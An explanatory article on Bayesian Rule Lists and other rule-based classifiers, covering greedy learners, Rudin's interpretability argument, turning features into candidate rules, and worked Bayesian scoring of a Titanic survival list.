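# Bayesian Rule Lists and Other Rule-Based Classifiers as Transparent Alternatives to Neural Networks

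## What rule lists and rule sets are, and the case for using them

A rule list, often called a decision list, is a classifier (a program that assigns a label to a case) written as a short sequence of if-then statements. The user works down the list to the first statement that fits the case and takes its prediction. Rule lists are transparent, meaning that a person can read the whole decision procedure. Most neural networks are black boxes because they compute their output from thousands to billions of numerical weights, and nobody can follow the calculation by eye. People who want to know why a network made a prediction usually build a separate explanation afterwards. Rule lists have drawn most interest in medicine, credit and criminal justice, where the data come as tables with meaningful columns and a wrong decision can do serious harm.

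### A three-rule list, worked by hand

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a list that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. Their algorithm CORELS, which searches for a provably best list, learned it from the news organisation ProPublica's data on Broward County, Florida. In plain words:

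1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 19 with five prior offences fits rule 1, so the list predicts an arrest without checking the remaining rules, although he also fits rule 3. A woman of 30 with three prior offences doesn't fit rule 1 because of her age and sex, rule 2 because of her age, or rule 3 because it requires more than three prior offences. The last line therefore applies, and the list predicts no arrest.

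A *condition* is a true-or-false test on one feature, such as "more than three prior offences". The "if" part of a rule is its *antecedent*, which consists of one condition or several joined by "and". An antecedent's *support* is the number or share of training examples that satisfy it, regardless of the rule's position in the list. A rule *captures* an example if it is the first rule in the list that applies to it. If the 19-year-old were in the training data, he would count towards the support of the antecedents in rules 1 and 3, but only rule 1 would capture him. The final "else" is the *default rule*, which captures every example that no earlier rule captures.

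Some rule lists give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) fitted one to data on the Titanic's passengers in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, the paper that introduced Bayesian Rule Lists. The list gives adult men a 21% chance of survival. Among the remaining passengers, it gives those in third class 44%, those in first class 96%, and everyone else 88%. The 44% applies only to women and children in third class, because the first rule already covers adult men.

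A *rule set* (or decision set) is an unordered collection of rules. A reader can interpret each rule on its own, but two rules may give the same case different labels, and the classifier then needs an extra mechanism to resolve the conflict. Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, thought that ordered lists lose some readability because each rule depends on those above it, and that unordered sets lose some because the mechanism for resolving conflicts means the rules can no longer be read as plain logic.

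### Lists and trees

In a decision tree, each node tests a condition, the answer determines which of two branches a case follows, and each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. Any rule list is a one-sided decision tree in which each node tests one rule's antecedent, "true" leads straight to a prediction, and "false" leads to the next antecedent.

A decision tree can be converted into a rule list by writing one rule per leaf. Suppose a tree first tests whether a patient is over 60, then tests the older patients for diabetes and the younger ones for smoking, and predicts high risk whenever the second test is positive. Joining the conditions along each path gives "if over 60 and diabetic, high risk; else if 60 or under and a smoker, high risk; else low risk". Each patient reaches only one leaf, so the first two rules could be in either order. When there are only two labels, only the leaves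 with one of those labels need rules, because the default covers the rest.

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, used this construction to prove that lists with at most *k* conditions per rule can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and more. When *k* = 1, for example, a tree tests a single feature, while a list can test a different feature in each rule. The equivalent list may not be short, since a tree with fifty "yes" leaves turns into fifty rules. The equivalence also means that finding the best list is a version of finding the best tree, which is known to be computationally hard, so most learners have taken shortcuts.

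To judge those shortcuts, researchers fit a model on *training data* and measure its performance on *test data* held out from fitting. In *cross-validation*, they split the data into equal parts, often five or ten, test on each part in turn after training on the others, and average the results. *AUC* is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

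### The greedy learners

Rivest defined a decision list as a series of pairs (*f*₁, *v*₁), …, (*f*ᵣ, *v*ᵣ), where each *f* is an antecedent, each *v* is 0 or 1, and the last *f* is always true. The output for a case is the *v* paired with the first *f* the case satisfies. He described such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions listed first. His main result was that, for fixed *k*, an algorithm can efficiently find a list with at most *k* conditions per rule that fits all the examples, if one exists. This is possible because the number of possible antecedents grows only polynomially with the number of features when *k* is fixed.

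Real data contain errors, though, and a list that fits every example is partly fitting those errors. Clark and Niblett built CN2 for noisy data. To find a rule, the algorithm starts with an empty antecedent, adds conditions one at a time, and keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step. It scores each candidate by the entropy of the examples it covers, −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of those examples that belong to class *i*. Lower scores are better because purer groups have lower entropy. A significance test rejects patterns that chance could easily have produced. CN2 then adds the best rule to the list, removes the examples it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. When no candidate passes the test, CN2 adds a default rule that predicts the most common class. The procedure is *greedy*, meaning it takes the rule that looks best at each step and never revisits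 earlier choices.

*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which made rule learning fast on large noisy datasets. RIPPER builds on an earlier algorithm called IREP, which uses two-thirds of the remaining examples to grow a rule, adding conditions until it covers no negative examples, and the other third to prune it. Cohen found that IREP's pruning score could rank a rule covering 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples above one covering 1,000 positives and a single negative. He replaced the score with (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*), where *p* and *n* are the numbers of positive and negative examples covered, changed the stopping criterion, and added a final pass that revises the finished rules. RIPPER matched or beat C4.5rules, a leading rule learner of the day, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. It was also much faster, keeping IREP's nearly linear scaling. On one artificial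 problem with 500,000 examples, Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would need about 79 years of computing time, compared with roughly seven minutes for IREP.

Associative classifiers first find rules, then choose among them. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998) introduced one called CBA in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*. CBA collects every rule above a minimum support and a minimum *confidence*, which is the share of cases satisfying the antecedent that have the predicted label. If three of ten cases satisfy an antecedent and two of those three have the label, confidence is 66.7%. (Liu and colleagues count only the cases with the right label toward a rule's support, so it is 20% here. The antecedent's own support, as defined above, is 30%.) CBA sorts the rules by confidence, breaking ties by support, and goes through them once in that order. It keeps each rule that correctly classifies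 at least one case not yet covered, then cuts the list off where total training error was lowest. Liu and colleagues knew that this was a heuristic. An exhaustive search over *m* rules would have to compare 2ᵐ subsets, even ignoring the order of the rules, and *m* can exceed 10,000.

### What greed costs

Each rule in a greedy list removes the examples it covers, so a poor first choice distorts every rule that follows. Letham and colleagues point out a similar problem in trees, where a bad split at the top can hurt both accuracy and readability. They compared their Bayesian method with greedy tree learners on finished tic-tac-toe boards, where the task is to say whether player X has won. A perfect answer needs only eight rules, one for each way to get three in a row. In five-fold cross-validation, the Bayesian method found those eight rules every time and scored 100%. Two greedy tree learners,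 C5.0 and CART, scored 94% and 90%, although a tree can represent the perfect answer too. The test favored the Bayesian method because the data contain no noise and the researchers had set its prior to expect about eight rules of three conditions each.

*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy trees with provably optimal ones on 109 real datasets and found that the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. Earlier studies had disagreed about this, mostly because some capped the depth of the greedy tree and others let it grow. With a cap, the greedy method fails to find the optimal tree however much data it gets. Without one, the greedy tree's accuracy catches up with or passes the optimal tree's, but the greedy tree stays larger. Greedy training is therefore a relatively small disadvantage for a user who cares only about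 accuracy, but a considerable one for a user who wants to read the model. Rule lists are a restricted kind of tree, so the same probably holds for them, though this experiment did not test it.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for preferring models like these is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, published in a journal in 2019. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, co-wrote both the Bayesian Rule Lists paper and the CORELS paper, so she is arguing for methods she helped develop. She objects to using a black box for a serious decision and then fitting a second model to explain it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the field developed through work on low-stakes problems, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error matters little.

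Rudin's argument rests largely on her claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. She holds that on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or decision lists. She cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results, find mistakes in the data and reprocess it brought significant gains.

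Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model and make the black box unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. An explanation may also rely on different features from the black box. Criminal history and age correlate with race, so an explanatory model could use race to reproduce a risk score's predictions even if the score never used it. Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a network, but in one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog.

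Rudin's remaining objections concern daily use, and her example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, which is hard when they can't see what the score already includes. The score also needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error (about 73%, with 130 independent entries). These are good arguments against secrecy and long forms, but weaker ones against neural networks. As Rudin notes, COMPAS did not come from a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

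Rudin explains why accurate simple models might exist using the *Rashomon set*, the collection of all models of a given class whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. Finite data often leave many models nearly tied, and the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can read. She offers this as a theory that would explain what she has seen in practice, but it does not guarantee that such a model exists for any particular dataset. She also suggests banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or, less strictly, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform.

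### The replies

One reply is that some tasks need the accuracy of a black box. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had made this point two years earlier with a medical example in which transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short run but hinder better health care in the long run. He warned against giving up predictive power merely because an institution distrusts new methods. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but she allows that one could exist. She also concedes that transparent models take more expertise and harder computation, and that sparse rules make no sense on raw pixels. For images she points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes, which are very different from rule lists. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial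 Optimization*, see after-the-fact explanation as particularly important where transparency by design is infeasible, but they warn that such explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

The disagreement is narrower than Rudin's title suggests, and for tabular data it is largely an empirical question. Her evidence dates from 2018 and comes mostly from projects she worked on, so it supports trying a transparent model first but doesn't show how such a model would compare with the neural networks of 2026.

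The other reply is that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning. Rudin accepts this and says that each field has to define the word. Lipton distinguishes several meanings. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input and each part makes sense by itself. Another meaning is that people understand the training algorithm well enough to prove how it will behave. No type of model has these properties automatically, and Lipton adds that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

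The three-rule list above is easy to simulate, and anyone can understand its conditions. A list built on conditions like "component 17 above 0.4" would be just as short, but a judge would learn nothing from it. Length is a particular problem for lists because a case reaches the default rule only after failing every antecedent above it, while a balanced tree with a thousand leaves needs only about ten tests for any case.

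## Turning raw data into candidate rules

The Broward County list uses conditions such as "aged 21 to 23" and "more than three prior offences", but the raw data contain only each person's age and number of prior offences. Most rule-list learners need true-or-false conditions, so someone must first convert these numbers. The antecedents that occur often enough to be worth considering then become the *candidate rules*. The learner can use only these candidates, so even a perfect search won't recover a pattern lost at this stage.

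### Cutting columns into conditions

A column of categories needs little work because each value can become a condition, such as "third class". If a column has too many values, the user can merge some of them, as Yang, Rudin and Seltzer did in *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (2016), which introduced a faster version of Bayesian Rule Lists. The choice of conditions affects what the model looks like. On data about edible and poisonous mushrooms, their learner treated every value as a separate condition, while the tree learner CART could put any group of values in one split. The two models looked entirely different, though both were almost perfectly accurate.

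Numeric columns need thresholds. Suppose eight patients are aged 42, 48, 55, 61, 66, 70, 74 and 81, and the three oldest later had a stroke. A doctor might cut at the round number 60. A quantile cut, which puts equal numbers of patients on each side, falls at 63.5. An entropy-based method tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring ages and keeps the one that gives the purest groups, here 68. The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.61 after the cut at 60, 0.41 after the cut at 63.5, and zero after the cut at 68.

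Thresholds that come from the subject area, like 60, are familiar to the people who will read the rules. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021) gives blood pressure and body mass index as measurements with established clinical thresholds. Such thresholds can't overfit, because they don't come from the training data, but they may be wrong for the outcome being predicted.

Quantiles require neither an expert nor labels, and they handle skewed columns, where equal-width bands would leave some nearly empty. But if the user cuts a column into twenty quantile bands, each holds only 5% of the examples, so a minimum support of 10% excludes them all. One-sided conditions such as "over 60" mostly avoid this, since each covers several bands. But a range such as "aged 60 to 70" then takes two conditions, which leaves no room for any others if rules are limited to two.

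Entropy-based cuts put thresholds where the outcome changes. The algorithm finds the best cut, then repeats the search inside each part, so it needs a rule for when to stop. *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* describes a rule that adds a threshold only if the errors it removes outweigh the extra complexity. This tends to give more thresholds where the classes vary more. Other methods also use the labels. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) picks one threshold per feature with a chi-square test, and *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) collects thresholds from boosted one-split trees and discards the least important, keeping 40 to 100 conditions per dataset.

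Choosing thresholds before training always loses some information, as *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) points out, and the thresholds are usually chosen for each feature independently. If high blood pressure mattered only in older patients, the best threshold for all patients together could be wrong for older patients. Some methods avoid the problem by choosing thresholds during training.

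There is no standard number of thresholds. *ArborEnum* (2026) cites recent work that used three quantiles per feature, while *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) prepared one diabetes dataset twice, with about 6 and about 500 candidate quantiles per feature. The most useful test is in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026), which varied the maximum number of bands from 5 to 100 on five datasets. The average number of conditions rose from 101 to 512, and the median training time rose from 1.5 to 120 seconds. Test accuracy rose by half a percentage point between 5 and 20 bands, then stayed flat. The experiment covered only trees and split the data into training and test sets only once, but it suggests starting with about 20 bands rather than 100.

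### Counting which conditions occur together

Once the conditions exist, the task is to find combinations that enough examples satisfy. The usual tool is *frequent itemset mining*, which researchers originally developed to find products that shoppers often buy together, as Borgelt recounts in *Frequent item set mining* (2012). Each example takes the place of a shopping basket, and each condition the place of a product. Here is a table for eight other patients:

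| Patient | Over 60 | High blood pressure | Diabetes | Smoker | Earlier stroke | Outcome: new stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| 3 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| 4 | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| 5 | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 6 | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| 7 | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| 8 | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |

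Suppose the minimum support is three patients. The outcome column plays no part in the counting.

1. Count the single conditions. "Over 60" has a support of six, high blood pressure five, diabetes four, smoking four and an earlier stroke two. The earlier stroke drops out.
2. Join the four survivors into six pairs and count again. "Over 60 and high blood pressure" has a support of four. "Over 60 and diabetes" and "high blood pressure and diabetes" have three each. The three pairs that include smoking have two or fewer and drop out.
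3. Join the surviving pairs into triples. The only triple whose pairs all survived is "over 60, high blood pressure and diabetes". It applies to two patients, so it drops out and the search ends.

The seven remaining antecedents are four single conditions and three pairs. The algorithm had to count only 12 of the 31 possible combinations because adding a condition never raises support. Everyone who is over 60 and diabetic is also over 60, so if a combination is too rare, every longer combination that contains it is too.

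This level-by-level method is called Apriori. Eclat instead keeps a list of patients for each condition and intersects the lists. "Over 60" applies to patients 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and high blood pressure to 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the pair applies to 1, 2, 3 and 6. FP-Growth compresses the table into a tree and searches the tree piece by piece. *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (2025) explains that this removes the need to generate candidates and then count them.

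Apriori, Eclat and FP-Growth return the same antecedents for the same limits, because each finds every combination that meets the limits and no others. Letham and colleagues therefore call the choice of algorithm unimportant for this purpose. The choice affects only time and memory. In 2012, Borgelt regarded Apriori as mainly of historical interest. *Comparing Dataset Characteristics that Favor the Apriori, Eclat or FP-Growth* (2017) found that Apriori ran out of memory much sooner than the other two, with FP-Growth slightly ahead of Eclat.

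### Keeping the number of candidates down

Five conditions allow only 31 combinations, but real tables are much wider. Letham and colleagues predicted strokes from 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and gender. Those 4,146 columns alone give about 8.6 million antecedents with up to two conditions, 11.9 billion with up to three, and 12.3 trillion with up to four.

A maximum length of two therefore still leaves millions of antecedents, and the minimum support has to remove most of them. A support threshold works well on medical records because most patients have only a few of the possible entries. If the average patient had 30 of the 4,146 entries on record, at most 300 entries could apply to 10% or more of patients. For the stroke data, Letham and colleagues split age at 50, 60, 70 and 80, with a condition for each side of every split. They required 10% support, about 1,000 patients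 in each training set, and allowed at most two conditions. That left between 2,162 and 2,240 antecedents, fewer than one in 3,800 of those possible.

Yang and colleagues instead chose the minimum support to reach a target number of antecedents. In most of their tests, they allowed one or two conditions per antecedent and tried minimum supports of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on until about 300 antecedents remained. For tic-tac-toe, they allowed three conditions because a winning line has three squares. They also ran larger tests, one with about 1,000 antecedents and a million examples, and another with 50,000 antecedents and 50,000 examples.

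The minimum support limit rests on the assumption that every rule in a good list captures some minimum number of examples. A rule can capture only examples that satisfy its antecedent, so an antecedent with too little support could never meet that minimum. A rule whose antecedent has high support may still fall short, because earlier rules may have captured most of the same examples.

A smaller collection of candidate antecedents makes the search easier. There are about 2.3 trillion possible ordered lists of five rules with 300 antecedents, and about 56 quadrillion with 2,240. A smaller collection may also reduce overfitting. Letham and colleagues cite their earlier proof that the VC dimension of rule lists, a measure of how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels, equals the number of candidate antecedents.

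### What goes wrong before learning starts

Misplaced thresholds are the best-documented problem with converting continuous features into conditions. Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, trained provably optimal trees of depth three on 16 datasets. On average, trees limited to ten quantile thresholds per feature were 0.7 percentage points less accurate on test data than trees free to use any threshold. Trees limited to thresholds from a boosted model were 1.0 point less accurate. Some datasets showed much larger losses. On a dataset of dry beans, accuracy was 79.9% with the boosted thresholds, 84.6% with quantiles and 86.8% with all thresholds. People accept such losses because using every threshold can require far more explicit conditions, 211,343 on this dataset compared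 with 160 for the quantiles.

On a dataset of page-layout blocks, an ordinary greedy tree that chose its own thresholds scored 96.0%, while the optimal tree with ten quantiles scored 94.8%. This suggests comparing a carefully optimised list with a small greedy tree trained on the raw numbers. If the tree scores higher, the list's thresholds are a likely cause. Plotting the outcome against the raw feature can then show where the risk changes and whether any threshold is nearby.

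Older learners that choose their own cut points for numeric features often perform worse when those features are divided into ranges beforehand. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) found that RIPPER lost accuracy on most of the datasets tested with this preprocessing. Results for C4.5 were more mixed. In *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*, the preprocessing helped on eight tasks and hurt on 12.

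The support limit can also remove the best predictor. In the table above, both patients with an earlier stroke had another one, but the first step removed that condition. The best remaining antecedent, "high blood pressure and diabetes", is right for two patients out of three. In the stroke data, where 14% of patients had a stroke, a condition present in 5% of patients, all of whom had strokes, would account for more than a third of the cases and still fail a 10% limit. A sign of this problem is a group of missed cases that share an uncommon feature, often among the examples that the default rule captures. The user can lower the limit, count support separately within each class, or add the antecedent by hand. Numeric columns can hide such patterns too, and *Using Discretization for Extending the Set of Predictive Features* (2018) describes a method that adds conditions for small groups of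 values that point strongly to one class.

Even in the small example, lowering the minimum support to two doubles the number of antecedents from seven to 14. "Earlier stroke" returns, but so do "earlier stroke and over 60", "earlier stroke and high blood pressure", and the combination of all three conditions. All four apply to the same two patients. Such duplicates waste search time, and they can make lists from different training sets look unstable even when the lists make nearly the same predictions. Borgelt describes a remedy, which is to keep only *generators*, combinations where removing any single condition raises the support. Only "earlier stroke" would remain of the four. This removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates, such as "over 60" and "over 61", which the user has to find by comparing the examples they cover.

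Standard mining also looks only for conditions that are present. Letham and colleagues mined antecedents such as "diabetes and heart disease" but not "not diabetes", although other techniques can find negations. If negations are added to a wide table, the support limit filters out too few of them. For example, if two drugs each appear in fewer than 10% of records, at least 80% of patients take neither, so that pair of negations would pass the limit, as would millions of others. The order of the rules partly compensates for missing negations, because a rule for heart disease placed below one for diabetes applies only to people without diabetes. If the learner often uses a rule only to exclude a group from the next one, adding a few hand-picked negations may shorten the list.

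The last error is choosing label-based cuts on the whole table before splitting it into training and test data. The test labels then influence the conditions, so test accuracy comes out too high. The user discovers the error only when performance drops on new cases, or when they repeat the cross-validation with the cuts made inside each training set. Letham and colleagues mined their antecedents separately for each of the five training sets, which is why they report a range rather than a single number. Quantiles computed on the whole table leak less information about the test data because they ignore the labels, and age cuts fixed in advance leak none.

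## Scoring a rule list with a Bayesian prior

A few hundred candidate antecedents allow trillions of lists, so a learner needs a score for comparing them. Training accuracy is a poor score because a longer list can nearly always fit the training data more closely. In Bayesian Rule Lists, Letham and colleagues instead score a list by its *posterior* probability, which is how plausible the list is in light of the training labels. Bayes' rule gives this as a product:

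posterior of the list ∝ prior of the list × likelihood of the labels

The *prior* is how plausible the list was before anyone saw the labels, and it favours short lists. The *likelihood* is the probability of the training labels if the list is correct. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The omitted constant is the same for every list, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

### The prior

Letham and colleagues define the prior through a recipe for building a list at random.

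1. Draw the number of rules *m*, not counting the default rule, from a Poisson distribution with parameter λ, cut off at the number of candidates *M*. The probability of *m* rules is (λᵐ/*m*!) / Σⱼ(λʲ/*j*!), with *j* running from 0 to *M*. If λ is 3, two rules and three rules each have a probability of 22%, six rules have 5%, and ten have less than 0.1%.
2. For each rule, draw the number of conditions *c* from a Poisson distribution with parameter η, leaving out zero and any size with no unused candidates. The probability of *c* conditions is (ηᶜ/*c*!) / Σₖ(ηᵏ/*k*!), where *k* runs over the sizes still available. If η is 1 and rules can have at most two conditions, one condition has a probability of 2/3 and two conditions have 1/3.
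3. Pick the rule's antecedent from the unused candidates of that size, all equally likely.

The prior probability of a list is the product of all these draws:

prior = *p*(*m*) × *p*(*c*₁) *p*(*a*₁) × *p*(*c*₂) *p*(*a*₂) × … × *p*(*c*ₘ) *p*(*a*ₘ)

where *a*ⱼ is the antecedent of rule *j* and each factor takes account of the candidates already used.

The third draw makes a rule's prior probability depend on how many candidates there are. With 200 unused single-condition candidates, each has a prior probability of 2/3 × 1/200, or 1 in 300. With 2,000, each has a prior probability of 1 in 3,000. Mining ten times as many antecedents therefore makes each rule about ten times less probable under the prior, even if λ and η stay the same. This is reasonable because a larger collection carries a greater risk of overfitting.

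Antecedents of the same size need not be equally likely under the prior. Letham and colleagues suggest that a user could favour antecedents that cost less to check, so the prior for a list used by doctors might give more weight to questions about medical history than to scans.

### The likelihood

Each rule, including the default rule, has its own label probabilities. Suppose a rule captures *s* people who survived and *d* who died. If the true survival probability for this group is θ, the probability of those labels is θˢ(1 − θ)ᵈ. But θ is unknown, so the model gives it its own prior and averages this probability over the possible values of θ. The prior is a Beta distribution for two labels and a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the Beta, for more than two.

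The parameters of this distribution, one α for each label, act as *pseudo-counts*, or imaginary examples added to the real ones. Letham and colleagues set every α to 1, which for two labels makes all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The average is then

∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ᵈ dθ = *s*! *d*! / (*s* + *d* + 1)!

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For other values of α, the factorials become gamma functions, which extend the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(*n* + 1) = *n*!. Apart from a constant, the result is

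Γ(*s* + α₁) Γ(*d* + α₀) / Γ(*s* + *d* + α₁ + α₀)

where α₁ is the pseudo-count for survivors and α₀ the one for deaths. The likelihood of the whole list is the product of these terms over all its rules and the default.

A rule that captures three survivors and nobody else scores 3! × 0! / 4! = 1/4, while one that captures two survivors and one death scores 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12. Purer groups score higher, so rules that separate the labels increase the likelihood.

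The averaging also penalises useless rules, even before the prior is applied. Suppose half of a group of 100 people survived, and a new rule splits the group into two groups of 50, each with half surviving. The rule does not improve the predictions, and the likelihood falls to about a quarter of its earlier value. This happens because the split list has two unknown probabilities instead of one, so it spreads its probability over more possible outcomes.

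Letham and colleagues drop the constant Γ(Σα) / ∏Γ(α) when they simplify the formula, but code that handles more than two labels should keep it. The constant appears once for every rule, so dropping it can change comparisons between lists of different lengths. With α = 1, the constant equals 1 for two labels, so dropping it has no effect. For three labels it equals 2, so dropping it halves the score for each extra rule.

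### Probabilities and credible intervals

Once the list is fixed, θ for each rule has a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + α₁ and *d* + α₀. With α = 1, its average is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *d* + 2), which the list shows as the rule's prediction. A rule that captures four survivors and no deaths therefore predicts an 83% (5/6) chance of survival rather than 100%.

A 95% *credible interval* runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the same distribution. Given the model and the list, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Rules that capture more people have narrower intervals. The interval is calculated for a fixed list, so it leaves out any doubt about whether these are the right rules. It also doesn't account for the learner having chosen the rules because they fitted the same data well.

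### The Titanic list, step by step

The R Project, which develops the statistical language R, distributes a table of the 2,201 people on board the Titanic by class, sex, age and survival. The figures come from the British Board of Trade's inquiry, and the R Project's *Survival of passengers on the Titanic* warns that primary sources disagree on the exact numbers. Applying the four-line list of Letham and colleagues to the full table with α = 1 gives these results:

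| Rule | Survived / died | Survival, full table | Survival, Letham and colleagues | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and adult | 338 / 1,329 | 20% (18–22%) | 21% (19–23%) | −844.21 |
| Otherwise, third class | 103 / 141 | 42% (36–48%) | 44% (38–51%) | −168.69 |
| Otherwise, first class | 146 / 4 | 97% (93–99%) | 96% (92–99%) | −21.84 |
| Otherwise (default) | 124 / 16 | 88% (82–93%) | 88% (82–94%) | −52.45 |

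The brackets hold 95% credible intervals. The published percentages differ slightly from those for the full table. Letham and colleagues don't explain why, but fitting the list to only part of the data would produce small differences like these.

The last column uses natural logarithms because the likelihoods themselves are too small to print. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihoods, and their sum is about −1,087.2.

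If the list stops after the first rule, its default covers 373 survivors and 161 deaths, with a log likelihood of −329.88. Adding the first rule's −844.21 gives a total of about −1,174.1, so the two extra rules in the longer list raise the log likelihood by 86.9.

The prior cost of those rules is small. There are eight single conditions: four for class (including crew), two for sex and two for age. Let λ = 3 and η = 1, with at most two conditions per rule. The terms for "male and adult" appear in both lists and cancel, leaving:

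- 1.5 for the length, because three rules are 1.5 times as probable as one when λ is 3;
- 2/3 × 2/3 for the sizes, because both extra rules have a single condition;
- 1/8 × 1/7 for the choice of "third class" and then "first class" from the single conditions.

The product is 1/84, and its natural logarithm is −4.4, so the longer list was 84 times less probable than the one-rule list before taking the labels into account. With the labels included, the longer list has a net gain of 82.5 in log probability, which makes it more than 10³⁵ times as probable.

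Most of this gain comes from the third-class rule. Without the first-class rule, the default would cover 270 survivors and 20 deaths, and the log likelihood would fall by only 1.8. Including the rule lowers the log prior by 2.4, so the list without it is about 1.8 times as probable as the published one. *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, a 2013 forerunner by Letham, Rudin and colleagues that used a different prior, contains exactly this shorter list. These calculations compare only three lists, so they don't establish which list is the most probable overall.

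### Setting λ, η and α

Letham and colleagues recommend setting λ to the number of rules the user expects to need, and η to the number of conditions per rule. For tic-tac-toe they chose 8 and 3. For the stroke data they chose 3 and 1, aiming for a list about as complex as the score that doctors already used.

The expected list length is close to λ when there are many candidate antecedents. The average number of conditions per rule is less close to η, because the prior excludes antecedents with no conditions. With η = 1 and at most two conditions, the average is 1.33. With η = 3 and at most three, it is about 2.1.

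Yang and colleagues started with no firm belief about list length, so they ran their learner once with λ = 5 and then reset λ to the length of the list it returned. This was faster than choosing λ by cross-validation. They fixed η at 1. Anyone using this procedure should do the first run on the training data only, so that the test data don't influence λ.

The software's manual page by Yang, Chen and colleagues, *fit the scalable bayesian rule lists model*, lists defaults of λ = 10 and η = 1, with α fixed at 1. By default the package also mines only single-condition antecedents, so every rule has the same size and η has no effect until the user raises the maximum number of conditions per rule.

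Other rule learners also commonly set α to 1. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from collections of decision trees, calls this the standard Laplace choice. It can give misleading estimates when the outcome is rare and a rule captures few people. For example, a rule that captures ten patients, none of whom had a stroke, predicts a risk of 1/12, or about 8%, even if the true risk is below 1%. Letham and colleagues mention estimating α from the data as an alternative.

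Much larger values suit other problems. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses parameters of 1,000,000 and 1 for tasks without noise and 5,000 and 1 for noisy ones, which assumes that a good program is almost always right. In a medical list, a prior like that would outweigh the patient counts, so a rule that was right for 90 patients out of 100 would still predict with near certainty.

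### When the data overwhelm the prior

The prior's penalty for a rule doesn't depend on the number of training examples, but every example multiplies the likelihood by another factor. If every count in the Titanic table were ten times larger, the first-class rule would raise the log likelihood by about 42 instead of 1.8. The penalty would still be 2.4, so the rule would go from barely worth considering to almost certain.

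λ therefore has a real effect only when the evidence for a rule is weak. In the original table, any λ above about 5.4 makes the published list more probable than the one without the first-class rule. But to make the one-rule list more probable than the published one, the user would have to set λ below 10⁻¹⁷.

On the stroke data, with 12,586 patients, λ = 3 still produced seven-line lists in all five cross-validation folds. For predicting who earns over $50,000 from census data on 45,121 people, Yang and colleagues show a list of 18 rules plus a default, although their procedure began with λ = 5. They also proved an upper limit on the length of the most probable list by working out when a list must score worse than one with no rules. Even with only ten features and about 100 examples of each label, the limit at λ = 3 is about 36 rules, twelve times λ.

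The earlier model's prior had a separate setting for its strength. Letham, Rudin and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 2 and 5 on standard benchmark data, but needed 700 on the stroke data to get a list of the length they wanted. This was partly because they had given extra weight to the rarer label to stop the model from predicting "no stroke" for everyone. With two labels, their weights made the data count four times as much.

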